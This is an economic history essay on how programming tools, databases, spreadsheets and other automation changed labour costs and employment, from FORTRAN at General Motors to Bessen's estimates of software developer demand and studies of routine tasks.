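The speed-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much of General Motors' cost FORTRAN affected. Suppose coding was a share *s* of the total cost, and FORTRAN divided that share by *k* and left the rest unchanged. A 2.5-fold saving leaves 0.4 of the old cost, so (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* = 0.4, which gives *s* = 0.6 / (1 − 1/*k*). Coding was then 75 per cent of the old cost if *k* was 5, or 67 per cent if *k* was 10. Even a compiler that eliminated the cost of coding would have reduced the total only fourfold or threefold, compared with the 2.5-fold reduction from the first version of FORTRAN.

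These shares look close to other estimates from the period, but the agreement is partly luck. Backus and colleagues wrote in 1957 that preparing the problem made up about two-thirds of the cost of most scientific computing. Their total included production runs, while General Motors' apparently didn't.

The calculation also mixes two measures, because the 5-to-10-fold figure is for people's effort and the 2.5-fold figure is for money, including computer time. Ryckman didn't say whether both figures came from the same programs. FORTRAN also added a new cost, the computer time spent on compiling. If compiling cost 5 per cent of the old total, coding must have been 72 to 81 per cent of that total to leave the same overall saving.

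The biggest omission from General Motors' figures is the time spent formulating and analysing the problem before programming began, which a compiler does not shorten. If that work cost 25 for every 100 spent on the programming assignment before the compiler, the full cost fell from 125 to 65, a factor of 1.9. The actual cost of formulation is unknown. In 1957 Backus and colleagues thought that planning how to solve a problem was often a small job compared with coding it, which would keep the full saving close to a factor of 2.5.

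The larger figure has some independent support. In a review of programming tools, Clarke (1991) reported that commentators had suggested programmers produced about as many lines a day in the newer languages as in the older ones. If so, a language whose average statement replaces seven instructions should make coding about seven times as fast, which is within General Motors' range.

Harrison and Adrangi (1986), in *The Role of Programming Language in Estimating Software Development Costs*, later studied 279 software projects at the US Department of Defense and found that projects of a given size took less effort in FORTRAN, COBOL or PL/1 than in assembly language. (COBOL was the main language for business programs, and PL/1 was used for both business and science.) The direction of the effect is therefore well established, whatever its size.

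### More programs, larger programs and new programmers

By the end of 1957, eight months after the compiler arrived, FORTRAN programs made up 40 per cent of the load on General Motors' IBM 704. A survey of 26 centres in April 1958 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. This is good evidence that the savings were real, because the users could compare FORTRAN with assembly language every day and nobody made them switch.

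General Motors needed other software to get the full benefit of FORTRAN. As delivered, FORTRAN required exclusive use of the computer. A programmer had to set up four tape units, a printer, a card reader and a card punch, then carry punched cards from one machine to another, which rarely took less than 10 or 15 minutes. General Motors had already written a system that ran jobs one after another without these pauses, and it had FORTRAN working under a similar system within a month. A computer centre without such a system would have lost part of its saving to these delays.

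Much of the early FORTRAN workload was old programs that the staff had converted, but a larger part came from people outside the programming group. The laboratories had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, who had become a bottleneck. Ryckman thought it was more important that FORTRAN let engineers and scientists write their own programs, which had been one of Backus's aims from the start, than that it made the programmers more productive. He estimated that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the programming group had carried on alone in assembly language.

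This makes the labour saving harder to measure. An engineer who writes a program spends hours that don't appear in the programming group's accounts, so those accounts overstate the saving. But the engineer no longer has to explain the problem to a programmer and check that the programmer understood it, which could save time for both, and the company's figures don't include that either.

Ryckman said that the measured savings soon meant less in practice, because people also began writing larger and more complex programs that had no hand-coded equivalent. At first, programs of more than 300 or 400 statements were rarely worth attempting, because correcting one error meant compiling the whole program again and the 704 broke down too often for long runs. The next version of FORTRAN let people compile parts of a program separately. Backus mentions a program for proving theorems in geometry that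 he expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. Some users told him that writing such programs would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to manage the details of machine code.

If a centre uses a fourfold saving to write programs four times as large, it produces more for the same spending on programming, but a comparison of cost per project would show no gain. Larger programs may also create extra work. Clarke describes how success with the languages of FORTRAN's generation encouraged more ambitious projects in the 1970s, which needed more supervisors and meetings, so each person spent less of the day on productive work. He cites several studies that found little change in productivity over that period.

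### Why early databases disappointed programmers

By the late 1960s, many business programs mainly found and updated stored records, and FORTRAN and COBOL compilers did little to simplify that work. The first database systems handled much of the detail of reading and writing files, but programmers still had to know how the records were linked.

Suppose a firm wants the hourly fees of all the lawyers in its records who live in New Jersey. In one common type of database, a program would find the New Jersey record, follow a link to the first lawyer, copy the fee, follow the next link, and so on to the end of the chain. If the designers hadn't linked states to lawyers, the program would have to read every lawyer's record and check the state. If they later rearranged the records or added an index, someone might have to rewrite the program.

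In a relational database, the same request is a statement of what the user wants. Corcoran and Macmillan (1982), in *A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, give it in SEQUEL, an early form of the query language SQL:

```
SELECT HOUR-FEE
FROM LAWYERS
WHERE HOMESTATE = NEW JERSEY
```

LAWYERS is a table with one row for each lawyer. The query contains no links, no loop and no test for the end of the list, because the database system works out how to find the rows. A user can also combine tables, for example by matching lawyers' names with a table of court cases to list the fees for each case. If someone adds an index, the system can use it without any change to the query.

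Edgar Codd, who had proposed the relational model, received the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in 1981. In his lecture, Codd (1981), in *Relational Database*, asked why the earlier database systems had "failed as productivity boosters" when so many people had expected them to help programmers. He gave three reasons:

- The systems made programmers think about links and other details of storage that had nothing to do with the information they wanted.
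- They had no commands for handling many records at once, so programmers had to write loops that fetched one record at a time.
- Their designers paid too little attention to people who wanted to question the database directly, especially with questions that nobody had planned for.

Codd thought that maintenance suffered as much as new development. Because small changes in storage forced changes in programs, firms spent a long time trying to perfect the database design before using it, and then more time rewriting programs when the design turned out to be wrong. If he was right, the relational model could save labour for years after a program was written, and those savings would not show up in a measurement of coding time.

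The lecture explains convincingly how the older systems wasted programmers' time, but it gives no figures for how much of that time a relational system would save. Codd was also criticising the competitors of his own invention, so he had an interest in finding fault with them. He reported that people who wrote SQL programs found it helpful to test a query at a terminal before putting it into a program. He also reported that of the 760 computer systems installed by one manufacturer, Tandem, more than 700 used its database of tables without links. This shows that such databases were practical in daily use, but not that they saved labour. Tandem's programmers still wrote their programs in a version of COBOL that handled one record at a time.

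As with FORTRAN, many people doubted that an automatic system could be fast enough. Codd answered that a good system would compile queries into efficient code and could use statistics about the data that a programmer wouldn't normally have. He expected it to match an average programmer on many simple requests and to do better on many complex ones. The prediction was reasonable, but again he gave no measurements to support it.

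Codd called relational databases a "foundation" for productivity because they help only with the part of a program that deals with shared data. If a programmer spends half their time on that part, even a database that eliminated the work entirely would only double their output.

### The promise of a tenfold gain

In the 1980s, software companies combined queries of this kind with tools for designing screens and reports, and sold the packages as *fourth-generation languages*. (The first three generations were machine code, assembly language, and languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL.) The user described the result, and the tool supplied most of the steps. Corcoran and Macmillan illustrate the appeal to firms with an imaginary manager who needs a report for the next day's board meeting and learns that the computing department can't schedule the work for another two years.

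The consultant James Martin wrote in 1982 that a language should be called "fourth-generation" only if people got results in a tenth of the time that COBOL took. Clarke says that marketing departments turned this casual remark into a definition. The Butler Cox Foundation (1985), the research service of a London consultancy, reported that hundreds of such tools already existed and that many suppliers promoted them as a way to raise productivity.

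Clarke thought such gains were possible only in the construction phase of a project, for very simple procedures, and when compared with a very naive developer. He based this on several earlier studies, including *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity* (Harel and McLean, 1985). If construction is half of a project, even a tenfold gain there makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

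Direct comparisons with COBOL gave very different results. Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application in COBOL and in two fourth-generation tools, dBase III and PC/Focus. Both tools needed less code than COBOL, but development was only about 15 per cent faster with dBase III and was about 90 per cent slower with PC/Focus. The COBOL program also ran much better. So shorter programs did not reliably take less work, probably because the developers lost time whenever the application needed something the tool didn't provide.

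Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, questioned the design of Misra and Jalics's experiment and objected to the conclusion that nobody needed fourth-generation languages. Misra and Jalics replied that they had never drawn that conclusion. Sheidler (1988), an employee of the company that sold PC/Focus, offered a 31-line program in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'* for a task that Misra and Jalics had said required a roundabout solution. Sheidler had an obvious interest in defending the product, but the example points to a real weakness, which is that an experiment with one application and a few developers can't separate the quality of a tool from how well those people know it.

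Verner and Tate (1988) report a more favourable result from New Zealand in *Estimating size and effort in fourth-generation development*. They helped build an information system for a correspondence school and recorded the effort at every stage, because they were sceptical of the claims and didn't know where any savings would appear. They found that the project took four to five times less effort than it would have in COBOL, a large gain but well short of tenfold. This was a single system that mainly stored and retrieved records, the kind of work these languages handle best.

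The broadest evidence comes from the consultancy Butler Cox. Its report *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (Woodward, 1989) analysed 344 projects by the firm's clients, about 85 per cent of them from the United Kingdom and the rest from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The report's main measure of productivity was an index calculated from each project's lines of code, effort and duration, but it also counted *function points*, which measure how much a program does for its users. Fourth-generation languages made up only 10 per cent of the code but supplied as much as 30 per cent of the function, so a line in these languages did, on average, nearly four times as much as a line in the others.

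Among projects of similar size, those that relied heavily on fourth-generation languages delivered functionality about three times as fast as those that used them little. This figure covers only the main-build stage, not the feasibility study, functional design or later maintenance. A threefold gain in the main build would make the whole project 1.5 times as fast if that stage took half of the project's effort, and 1.9 times as fast if it took 70 per cent.

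Even the threefold gain may not be entirely due to the languages. Woodward found that projects averaged 13 function points per person-month, but those on personal computers delivered 28 and those on one make of mainframe only 4. Teams did not choose their languages and computers independently. He also had too few projects in each language to judge them separately, and warned that he couldn't always tell cause from effect. But he studied real projects, and even the full threefold gain is well short of Martin's tenfold standard.

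Woodward also found that the use of fourth-generation languages hadn't grown much between 1986 and 1988, and that the need to maintain old programs cancelled out the gains on new ones. For example, a department that spends 60 per cent of its hours on old COBOL programs and 40 per cent on new projects would save only 13 per cent of its total hours if the new projects went 1.5 times as fast. It could lose that saving if the old programs needed a little more attention each year. Woodward advised his clients to rewrite old systems in the newer languages where they could, but that would have taken extra labour before it saved any.

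### A fair test

None of these studies follows comparable projects from the first request to retirement, so none measures the full saving. A good trial would take a few dozen pairs of similar applications and randomly assign the new tool to one of each pair. It would record everyone's hours at every stage, including those of engineers or managers who write their own programs, and add the costs of training and computer time. The trial would need to run for several years, because a tool that makes programs quicker to write may also make them harder to change or, as Codd expected of relational databases, easier.

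Researchers would also have to account for programs that grow. Half of the teams could build exactly what the customer first asked for, which would show how much labour the tool saves on a fixed job. The other half could add whatever the customer wanted within a fixed budget, which would show how much more customers get for the same money. The first group's total hours would fall sharply if savings in coding reached whole projects, but would hardly fall if design, testing and maintenance absorbed those savings, however fast the teams coded.

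It is too late to run such a trial on FORTRAN, but if the Service Bureau Corporation's records still exist, a historian could compare customers' total bills for FORTRAN and assembly-language jobs of the same kind. That would test Backus's 4-to-1 figure and show how much of the saving carried through to the total bill.

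## Whether demand grew enough to keep people employed

Compilers and spreadsheets made programs and budgets much cheaper to produce, even when design, testing and maintenance absorbed part of the saving. According to the expansion view, demand then grew so much that employers needed more staff. American job counts since 1979 fit this view for accountants and software developers, but not for bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers or drafters.

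*Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment counts by occupation for 1979, the year VisiCalc went on sale. The table compares some of them with the Bureau's latest figures, for 2024 or 2025. Total American employment grew by nearly 75 per cent between 1980 and 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so an occupation had to grow by about that much to keep its share of all jobs.

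| Occupation | 1979 | Latest | Change in number | Rough change in share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 830,000 | 1,580,000 | +90% | +9% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1,717,000 | 1,532,000 | −11% | −49% |
| Bank tellers | 415,000 | 339,000 | −18% | −53% |
| Drafters | 307,000 | 180,000 | −41% | −66% |
| Computer programmers | 231,000 | 121,000 | −48% | −70% |
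| Programmers, analysts, developers and testers | 447,000 | over 2 million | over +350% | over +150% |

### What a spreadsheet changed

Before VisiCalc, an accountant who changed one assumption in a budget had to recalculate every figure that depended on it. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant who became the program's first registered owner, told Goldstein in an interview for *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that a single change could take a day of erasing and re-adding.

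Suppose a budget has a column for each month, a column for the year's total, and rows for sales, revenue, materials, rent and profit. Sales grow by 2 per cent a month from January's figure. If an accountant changes January's sales, 51 other figures change too: 11 for sales in later months, 36 for monthly revenue, materials and profit, and 4 annual totals.

In a spreadsheet program, as Winograd (1996), in *The Spreadsheet*, explains, a cell can hold a formula as well as a word or a number. The first month of the budget might look like this, with column B for January and column C for February:

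```
B1  Sales in January     1000
B2  Revenue              B1 * 20
B3  Materials            B1 * 12
B4  Rent                 5000
B5  Profit               B2 - B3 - B4
C1  Sales in February    B1 * 1.02
```

When the user types 900 over the 1,000, the program changes January's profit from 3,000 to 2,200 and February's sales from 1,020 to 918, then updates the rest of the year.

Programmable calculators had already made the sums faster, but people still had to punch buttons and copy down numbers. Accountants still needed a programmer to use the financial programs on mainframe computers. Winograd thinks the important change was that accountants could build a financial model themselves, look at the result and immediately try something else.

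Clients soon asked for more of what Sneider called the "what-if game". They wanted to know what would happen to profits if the firm hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more money.

These extra questions can't have replaced the lost hours of arithmetic. If a new version of a budget took eight hours on paper and ten minutes on a computer, clients would have had to ask for 48 times as many versions to keep the same people busy recalculating. But the extra questions added to the remaining work of choosing assumptions and explaining results. Accountants did more of that work than clerks, so they had more to gain from what-if analysis.

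Much of the new calculation happened outside accountancy, so a count of accountants leaves out many of the people who did it. Goldstein mentions doctors who used spreadsheets for anaesthesia, a casino that used one to decide where to put its slot machines, and Wall Street bankers who modelled mergers.

### Clerks and accountants

The best-known figures on spreadsheets and jobs come from the podcast Planet Money. According to the BBC's account of them, the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. Official counts show changes in the same directions but of different sizes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* puts the number of clerks at 1,532,400 in 2025, about 185,000 fewer than in 1979. The bureau's *Accountants and Auditors* gives 1,579,800 accountants and auditors in 2024, about 750,000 more than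 in 1979.

Planet Money may have used another survey, an earlier year or a wider list of jobs. In 1979 the Bureau listed 174,000 operators of bookkeeping and billing machines separately from the clerks. Adding all of them would raise the loss to about 359,000, which is probably too high, because some people who do similar work today count as billing clerks.

Accountancy gained more jobs than it lost, but neither set of figures is adjusted for the growth of the workforce. If both occupations had kept their 1979 share of American jobs, there would now be about 1.45 million accountants and 3 million clerks. The actual numbers are about 130,000 higher for accountants and nearly 1.5 million lower for clerks. Together, the two occupations grew by 22 per cent while total employment grew by about 75 per cent.

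Evans points out in *Predicting AI job exposure* that the number of accountants kept rising through a century of calculating machines, mainframes, spreadsheets and business systems. Since each accountant could do far more calculation in 2020 than in 1920, this is good evidence that demand for accounting grew a lot. But clerks had done much of the work that the machines took over, so the number of accountants is a poor guide to total employment in accounting.

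Spreadsheets probably explain less of the clerks' decline than people commonly think. Clerks mainly record transactions, post them to the right accounts and check that the totals agree. A spreadsheet helps with the totals, but an accounting package does the posting too. A history by the blogger jannesklaas traces accounting software from mainframe payroll systems in the 1950s to Peachtree, which began selling packages for small computers in 1978, and QuickBooks, which appeared in 1991.

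Early progress was slow. General Electric's consultants expected a UNIVAC computer to run the payroll for 10,000 employees in two hours, but the first attempt hadn't finished after 40. Thirty years later, most accountants were still working with paper pads and adding machines, according to Roman Kepczyk, who joined an Arizona accounting firm in 1986.

National figures from the time also show little sign of a sudden loss. In *A look at occupational employment trends to the year 2000*, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1987) reported that clerical and other administrative support jobs grew by 35 per cent between 1972 and 1986, slightly faster than total employment. Only after 1979 did they grow slightly more slowly, by 9.5 per cent against 10.9 per cent. In 1983, Silvestri and colleagues at the Bureau forecast nearly 2 million bookkeepers and accounting clerks by 1995, about 16 per cent more than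 in 1982.

Economic growth is the obvious alternative to spreadsheets as an explanation for increased demand for accountants, since more firms and more employees mean more accounts to prepare. Regulation also added work. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Demand created by law depends very little on price, because a company still buys only one audit a year when audits get cheaper. UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, reports that a typical firm using more AI in its accounting pays roughly $425,000 less for audits. If the law fixes the number of audits, such savings are likely to reduce the number of auditors.

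The number of accountants may already have passed its peak. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites an analysis of Bureau data that found 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. But the article describes the fall as a shortage. Companies complained that they couldn't find enough qualified accountants, and the number of candidates for the main licensing exam was the lowest since 2006. If there was a shortage, employers wanted more accountants than they could hire, so the number employed understates demand.

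Pay can help to distinguish a shortage of workers from a shortage of work. In the Bureau's job profiles, the median pay of accountants rose by 2.4 per cent between 2024 and 2025, compared with 3.0 per cent for all workers. That doesn't look like a severe shortage of accountants, although the figures cover only one year. The Bureau still expects modest growth, to 1,652,600 accountants and auditors in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

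### Programmers who became developers

*Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office-Workers* (Paschell, 1958), the Bureau's study of how computers affected clerical workers, included a special report on programmers because the occupation was so new. By 1979 there were 231,000 programmers and 216,000 systems analysts, who worked out what a computer system had to do. Over the next three years both groups grew by more than 15 per cent, while total employment hardly changed. Employers still wanted more programmers after two decades of compilers.

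The later figures depend heavily on job titles. Fortune reports that the number of computer programmers rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to more than 700,000 in the early 2000s, then fell by about half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household-survey series *Employed full time* shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 352,000 in 2025. About three-quarters of that fall had happened by 2010, long before AI could write useful programs.

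Meanwhile, employers were hiring software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as people who find out what users need and design programs to meet those needs. Programmers turn the design into code, though some developers write the code themselves. The Bureau notes in *Computer Programmers* that the two jobs overlap in some businesses, and it expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to developers.

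The Bureau's 1979 list had no separate entry for software developers. Someone who designed and wrote programs that year was probably counted as a programmer or a systems analyst, and would probably be counted as a developer today. The number of people called programmers fell 48 per cent, from 231,000 in 1979 to 121,200 in 2024. It is fairer to compare the 447,000 programmers and systems analysts of 1979 with the 2,027,000 programmers, developers and testers in the latest counts. By that measure, employment is four and a half times its 1979 level, even though the later figure leaves out today's systems analysts.

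Different surveys also give very different totals. The Bureau's main occupational count, which relies on employers, shows 121,200 programmers in 2024, but the household survey found 325,000 working full time. The employer-based count shows 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, while Bessen gives 2.5 million for February 2026, probably from the household survey.

A likely reason for the difference is that people describe their own jobs differently from the way their employers classify them. People with two jobs can't explain why the employer figures are smaller, because employer surveys count them twice and the household survey counts them once (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1995). Because the figures differ, a comparison that starts with one survey and ends with the other could show a large rise or fall in employment that didn't happen.

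The Bureau expects the number of developers to grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035 and the number of programmers to fall by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034. Its older forecast, which Fortune quoted in early 2025, was more optimistic, with software development jobs growing by 17 per cent by 2033.

### What Bessen's output figures imply

In his March 2026 report, Bessen divided the value of American software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Output per developer rose by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output rose by about 9.3 per cent a year.

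These rates determine how fast the number of developers must have grown:

1. Growth of 9.3 per cent a year for 22 years multiplies output by about 7.1.
2. Growth of 3.9 per cent for 19 years and 6.0 per cent for 3 years multiplies output per developer by about 2.5, an average of 4.2 per cent a year.
3. The number of developers equals output divided by output per developer, so it grew by a factor of about 2.8, or roughly 5 per cent a year.

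Working backwards from today's 2.5 million gives about 880,000 developers in 2003. Part of the growth since then came from the change in job titles. Adding the full-time programmers in the household series gives about 1.4 million people in 2003 and 2.9 million now, or growth of about 3.4 per cent a year. That is still more than twice as fast as American employment has grown since 1980.

Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic. If prices fell as fast as output per developer rose and nothing else affected demand, his figures would imply an elasticity of a little over 2. But smartphones, cloud computing and a growing economy would have increased software sales even at constant prices. An elasticity of only 0.9 would have produced the same growth in output if these other causes had added about 5 per cent a year to demand.

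The difference matters for Bessen's forecast. He finds it hard to see why a 50 per cent rise in developers' productivity would fail to create jobs, since past improvements coincided with so much hiring. With an elasticity of 2, that rise would increase employment by half. With an elasticity of 0.9, employment would fall by about 4 per cent, and any job growth would have to come from new products or a larger economy. Bessen's figures fit both cases, so they are good evidence that productivity and employment can rise together, but only weak evidence that higher productivity caused the hiring.

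Errors in software prices would change the estimated elasticity. If software prices fell 4 percentage points a year faster than Bessen's figures assume, the implied elasticity would drop from a little over 2 to about 1.6. The estimate of job growth would stay the same, because price errors change output and output per developer by the same factor.

Bessen counts more than 400,000 additional developers since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, growth of about 5.5 per cent a year. Output per developer rose by 6.0 per cent a year, which implies that total output grew by almost 12 per cent a year, well above the 9.3 per cent average. Demand may have accelerated, or the job and output figures may not match closely over such a short period. Bessen calls the recent productivity data only suggestive.

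### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bessen also made bank tellers a standard example of an occupation that survived automation. He argued that cash machines let a bank run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. If the machines cut the number of tellers in a branch from 20 to 15, banks would need a third more branches to employ as many tellers as before.

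Teller counts support this account over a long period. There were 415,000 tellers in 1979 and 471,000 in 1982, excluding staff who opened new accounts, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists separately. The Bureau's *Employed full time* series for tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, when cash machines had been common for many years. That series excludes part-time tellers, so some of the increase could reflect longer hours rather than more tellers.

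Tellers did not keep these gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 tellers in 2025, including part-time workers, and predicts a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. The Bureau agrees that new branches drove the earlier growth. But customers who can deposit a cheque with a phone have less reason to visit a branch, and banks have been closing branches. The Bureau also expects newer machines to do more of tellers' work, such as issuing debit cards, and video links to let one teller serve customers in several places.

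Cash machines and banking apps both made banking cheaper and more convenient. The cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still went to the branch for other things. The app let them do many of those things at home, so they could use their banks more while needing tellers less. Teller jobs had survived the cash machine, but in 2007 they were still not safe.

### Drafters and the people they worked for

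Drafters turn engineers' and architects' sketches into technical drawings. Silvestri and colleagues expected computer-aided design to "severely limit" growth in drafting jobs, and forecast a small increase to 318,000 by 1995. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* counts only 180,200 in 2025. It explains that design software makes drafters more productive and lets engineers and architects do many drafting tasks themselves.

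The second effect can shrink an occupation even if demand for the product grows enough to replace all the hours saved. In this invented example, software halves the time each design takes and customers buy twice as many:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 100 | 200 |
| Hours per design | 10 | 5 |
| Total hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafters' part of the hours | 60% | 35% |
| Hours worked by drafters | 600 | 350 |
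| Hours worked by engineers | 400 | 650 |

The total amount of work stays the same, but drafters lose 42 per cent of theirs. They would have kept all their hours only if customers had bought more than three times as many designs as before.

Design software isn't the only likely cause of the decline. About a fifth of drafters work in manufacturing, where American employment has fallen for other reasons too. The Bureau expects the number of mechanical drafters to fall by 6 per cent by 2035, and the number of architectural and civil drafters, who are more involved in early design, to grow by 5 per cent. Typists probably lost work in much the same way as drafters, because word processors made it easy for managers to type their own letters. In 1987, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz were already predicting that the number of typists would fall.

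### What separates growth from decline

People almost certainly wanted more calculations, programs, drawings and banking than they did in 1979, so weak demand for what these occupations produced can't explain why some of them shrank. Accountants and developers gained because they decided what to calculate or build, and software let them carry out more of those decisions themselves. Drafters, clerks and programmers in the narrow sense mostly carried out decisions that other people had made. Tellers carried out customers' instructions and lost work when customers could give those instructions to a computer.

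This explanation fits the counts, but it was made after the fact and rests on a handful of famous occupations. It would have been hard to use in 1983, because bookkeepers also made judgements, and the Bureau's economists, who knew the occupations well, expected the number of bookkeepers to grow.

A proper test needs three figures for each kind of work: how much of it customers bought, how many hours each piece took, and how those hours were divided between occupations. The job counts combine all three. Accounting firms' old time sheets, where they survive, could separate them, because firms that bill by the hour record who worked for each client and for how long. If the total hours worked for clients held steady after spreadsheets arrived but the clerks' share fell, the clerks would have lost their jobs because accountants took over the work, rather than because demand was too low.

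Architects' archives could provide a similar test for drafters. Technical drawings usually carry the initials of whoever drew them, so a historian could count the sheets for similar buildings before and after a firm bought design software, and see how many the architects drew themselves.

For software developers, the most useful missing figure is how much sales grow when only the price falls. Researchers could estimate this by comparing custom software firms that use programming languages AI handled well early on with firms that use languages it learned later. If prices fell first in the early group and its sales then grew more than in proportion, demand would be elastic enough for cheaper software to create jobs. If sales grew less, new products and economic growth would explain more of the hiring since 2003, and faster coding by itself would leave fewer jobs for developers.

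## Which tasks software took over, and which workers gained

The number of accountants grew while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell, but these counts don't show which tasks software took over in each job. Pay should rise when software takes over the easy part of a job, because workers can spend more time on the part that needs training. If software takes over the difficult part, employers can hire people with less training, so pay should fall.

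### The routine-task account

Most research on this question starts from a 2003 article by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They divided tasks into routine and nonroutine, and into cognitive and manual, as *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) summarises. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and complement people in nonroutine ones. Some routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, require training.

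As computing gets cheaper, more firms give routine tasks to machines, and demand for the people who did them falls. Computers also make some nonroutine work more productive by finding information quickly. Lawyers can search more past cases, managers can see current market figures, and sales staff can learn more about their customers. Graduates hold many of these jobs, while people with less schooling do much routine office work, so cheaper computers should raise graduates' relative pay. Cleaners keep their tasks, but computers give them little help.

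The account predicts which tasks people will lose, but not how managers will combine the remaining tasks into jobs. A case study by the same three economists shows how much managers' choices can matter.

### One cheque-imaging system in two departments

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied a large American bank they called Cabot. They conducted 25 interviews over 15 months and watched work in each of two departments for about 10 hours. In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that made digital images of cheques, along with software that read the amounts. The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. The upstairs department handled the cheques that needed individual attention, about 3 per cent of the total, such as those involving overdrafts or stop-payment orders.

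Downstairs, a proof machine operator used to remove staples, type in each amount, and check that a customer's cheques added up to the total on the deposit slip. The software took over entering legible amounts, and managers split the remaining tasks among specialised workers. Hourly pay is in 1998 dollars.

| Task | 1988 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing staples and turning cheques the same way | Proof machine operator, $10.03 | Preparer, $9.51 |
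| Typing legible amounts | Proof machine operator, $10.03 | Computer |
| Typing amounts that were hard to read | Proof machine operator, $10.03 | Keyer, $10 plus a bonus |
| Finding errors in the totals | Proof machine operator, $10.03 | Image balancer, $11.00 |

The department needed 67 workers for every million cheques before the change and 53 afterwards. Its total staff still grew, because the bank bought other banks and had almost three times as many cheques to process.

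Upstairs, each clerk used to handle one type of problem. A large cheque that overdrew an account and also had a stop order on it could go to three clerks, each of whom had to find it in a box. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work, then made each clerk responsible for every problem on a given set of accounts. This reorganisation began before the imaging system was ready and cut the staff needed for 65,000 problem cheques from 650 to 530. Imaging then cut the number to 470, because clerks no longer had to search for paper.

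Average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 an hour to $13.50. The true rise may be smaller, because the earlier figure leaves out the fifth of the staff with the most responsibility, while the article gives the later one for the whole unit. High-school graduates had held nearly all of the 180 lost positions, but staff turnover was high, so the bank didn't have to lay anyone off. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter version of the study, reports that managers found it hard to teach workers to "see the whole picture". They began recruiting problem-solvers, which favoured college graduates.

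The case fits the routine-task account's prediction about which tasks computers take over, but the same technology produced narrow jobs downstairs and broader, better-paid ones upstairs. The technology didn't make either result inevitable, since some other banks with cheque imaging kept narrow jobs for problem cheques. What counted as routine also changed. The software could read only about 57 per cent of amounts in 1999, so the best keyers earned $13.50 an hour with their bonuses, more than anyone else in the core downstairs jobs. As the software improved, the bank needed fewer keyers per million cheques.

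### Four decades of job advertisements

In *New Technologies and the Labor Market* (2018), Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the whole range of occupations. They analysed 4.2 million job advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between 1960 and 2000. They searched for the names of 48 technologies, from the UNIVAC computer and FORTRAN to Java and Excel, and for words that describe five kinds of task. Mentions of the technologies rose from 0.01 to 0.19 per advertisement.

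They then tested whether advertisements that mentioned a technology also mentioned different tasks from other advertisements for the same occupation, allowing for the year and the length of the text. The table gives the median result for the 48 technologies in standard deviations, a measure of how much advertisements typically differ from one another.

| Kind of task | Some of the words | Change with one more mention of a technology |
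|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | analyse, design, plan, research | +0.09 |
| Nonroutine interactive | advise, negotiate, sell, teach | −0.18 |
| Nonroutine manual | repair, restore, serve | +0.02 |
| Routine cognitive | bookkeeping, calculate, correct | −0.07 |
| Routine manual | control, equip, operate | −0.07 |

The routine-task account predicts the rise in analytic tasks and the fall in routine ones. It does not predict the fall in interactive tasks, the largest change in the table, because nobody had reduced negotiating or teaching to rules. So these technologies favoured nonroutine analytic work, not nonroutine work in general.

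To check whether analytic jobs simply used more technology to begin with, Atalay and colleagues compared jobs with more similar titles, and then jobs in the same occupation and year. The results barely changed. But their method counts "develop" and "engineering" as analytic words, so an advertisement for someone to develop software in FORTRAN scores as analytic almost by definition. Advertisements also describe the people who will use a technology, not the people it replaces, so a typesetter who lost work to the page-layout program QuarkXPress would not appear in the results for that program.

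*The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper using the same newspapers, found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine tasks as movement between occupations did. Employment counts capture only movement between occupations, so they could miss half of the decline or more.

### How much of the skill premium came from software

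To estimate the effect on pay, Atalay and colleagues built a model in which workers choose an occupation and whether to use one of the technologies. They divided workers into 40 groups by sex, education and experience, and inferred each group's skill at each kind of task from its jobs and earnings in 2000. They then made the technologies too expensive for anyone in the model to use, and calculated what workers would have earned.

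The results are in *log points*, which are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between two amounts. Small changes in log points are close to percentage changes, but larger ones differ. A rise of 23 log points is a rise of 26 per cent, and a fall of 15 log points is a fall of 14 per cent. Economists use log points because successive changes add up exactly, unlike percentage changes.

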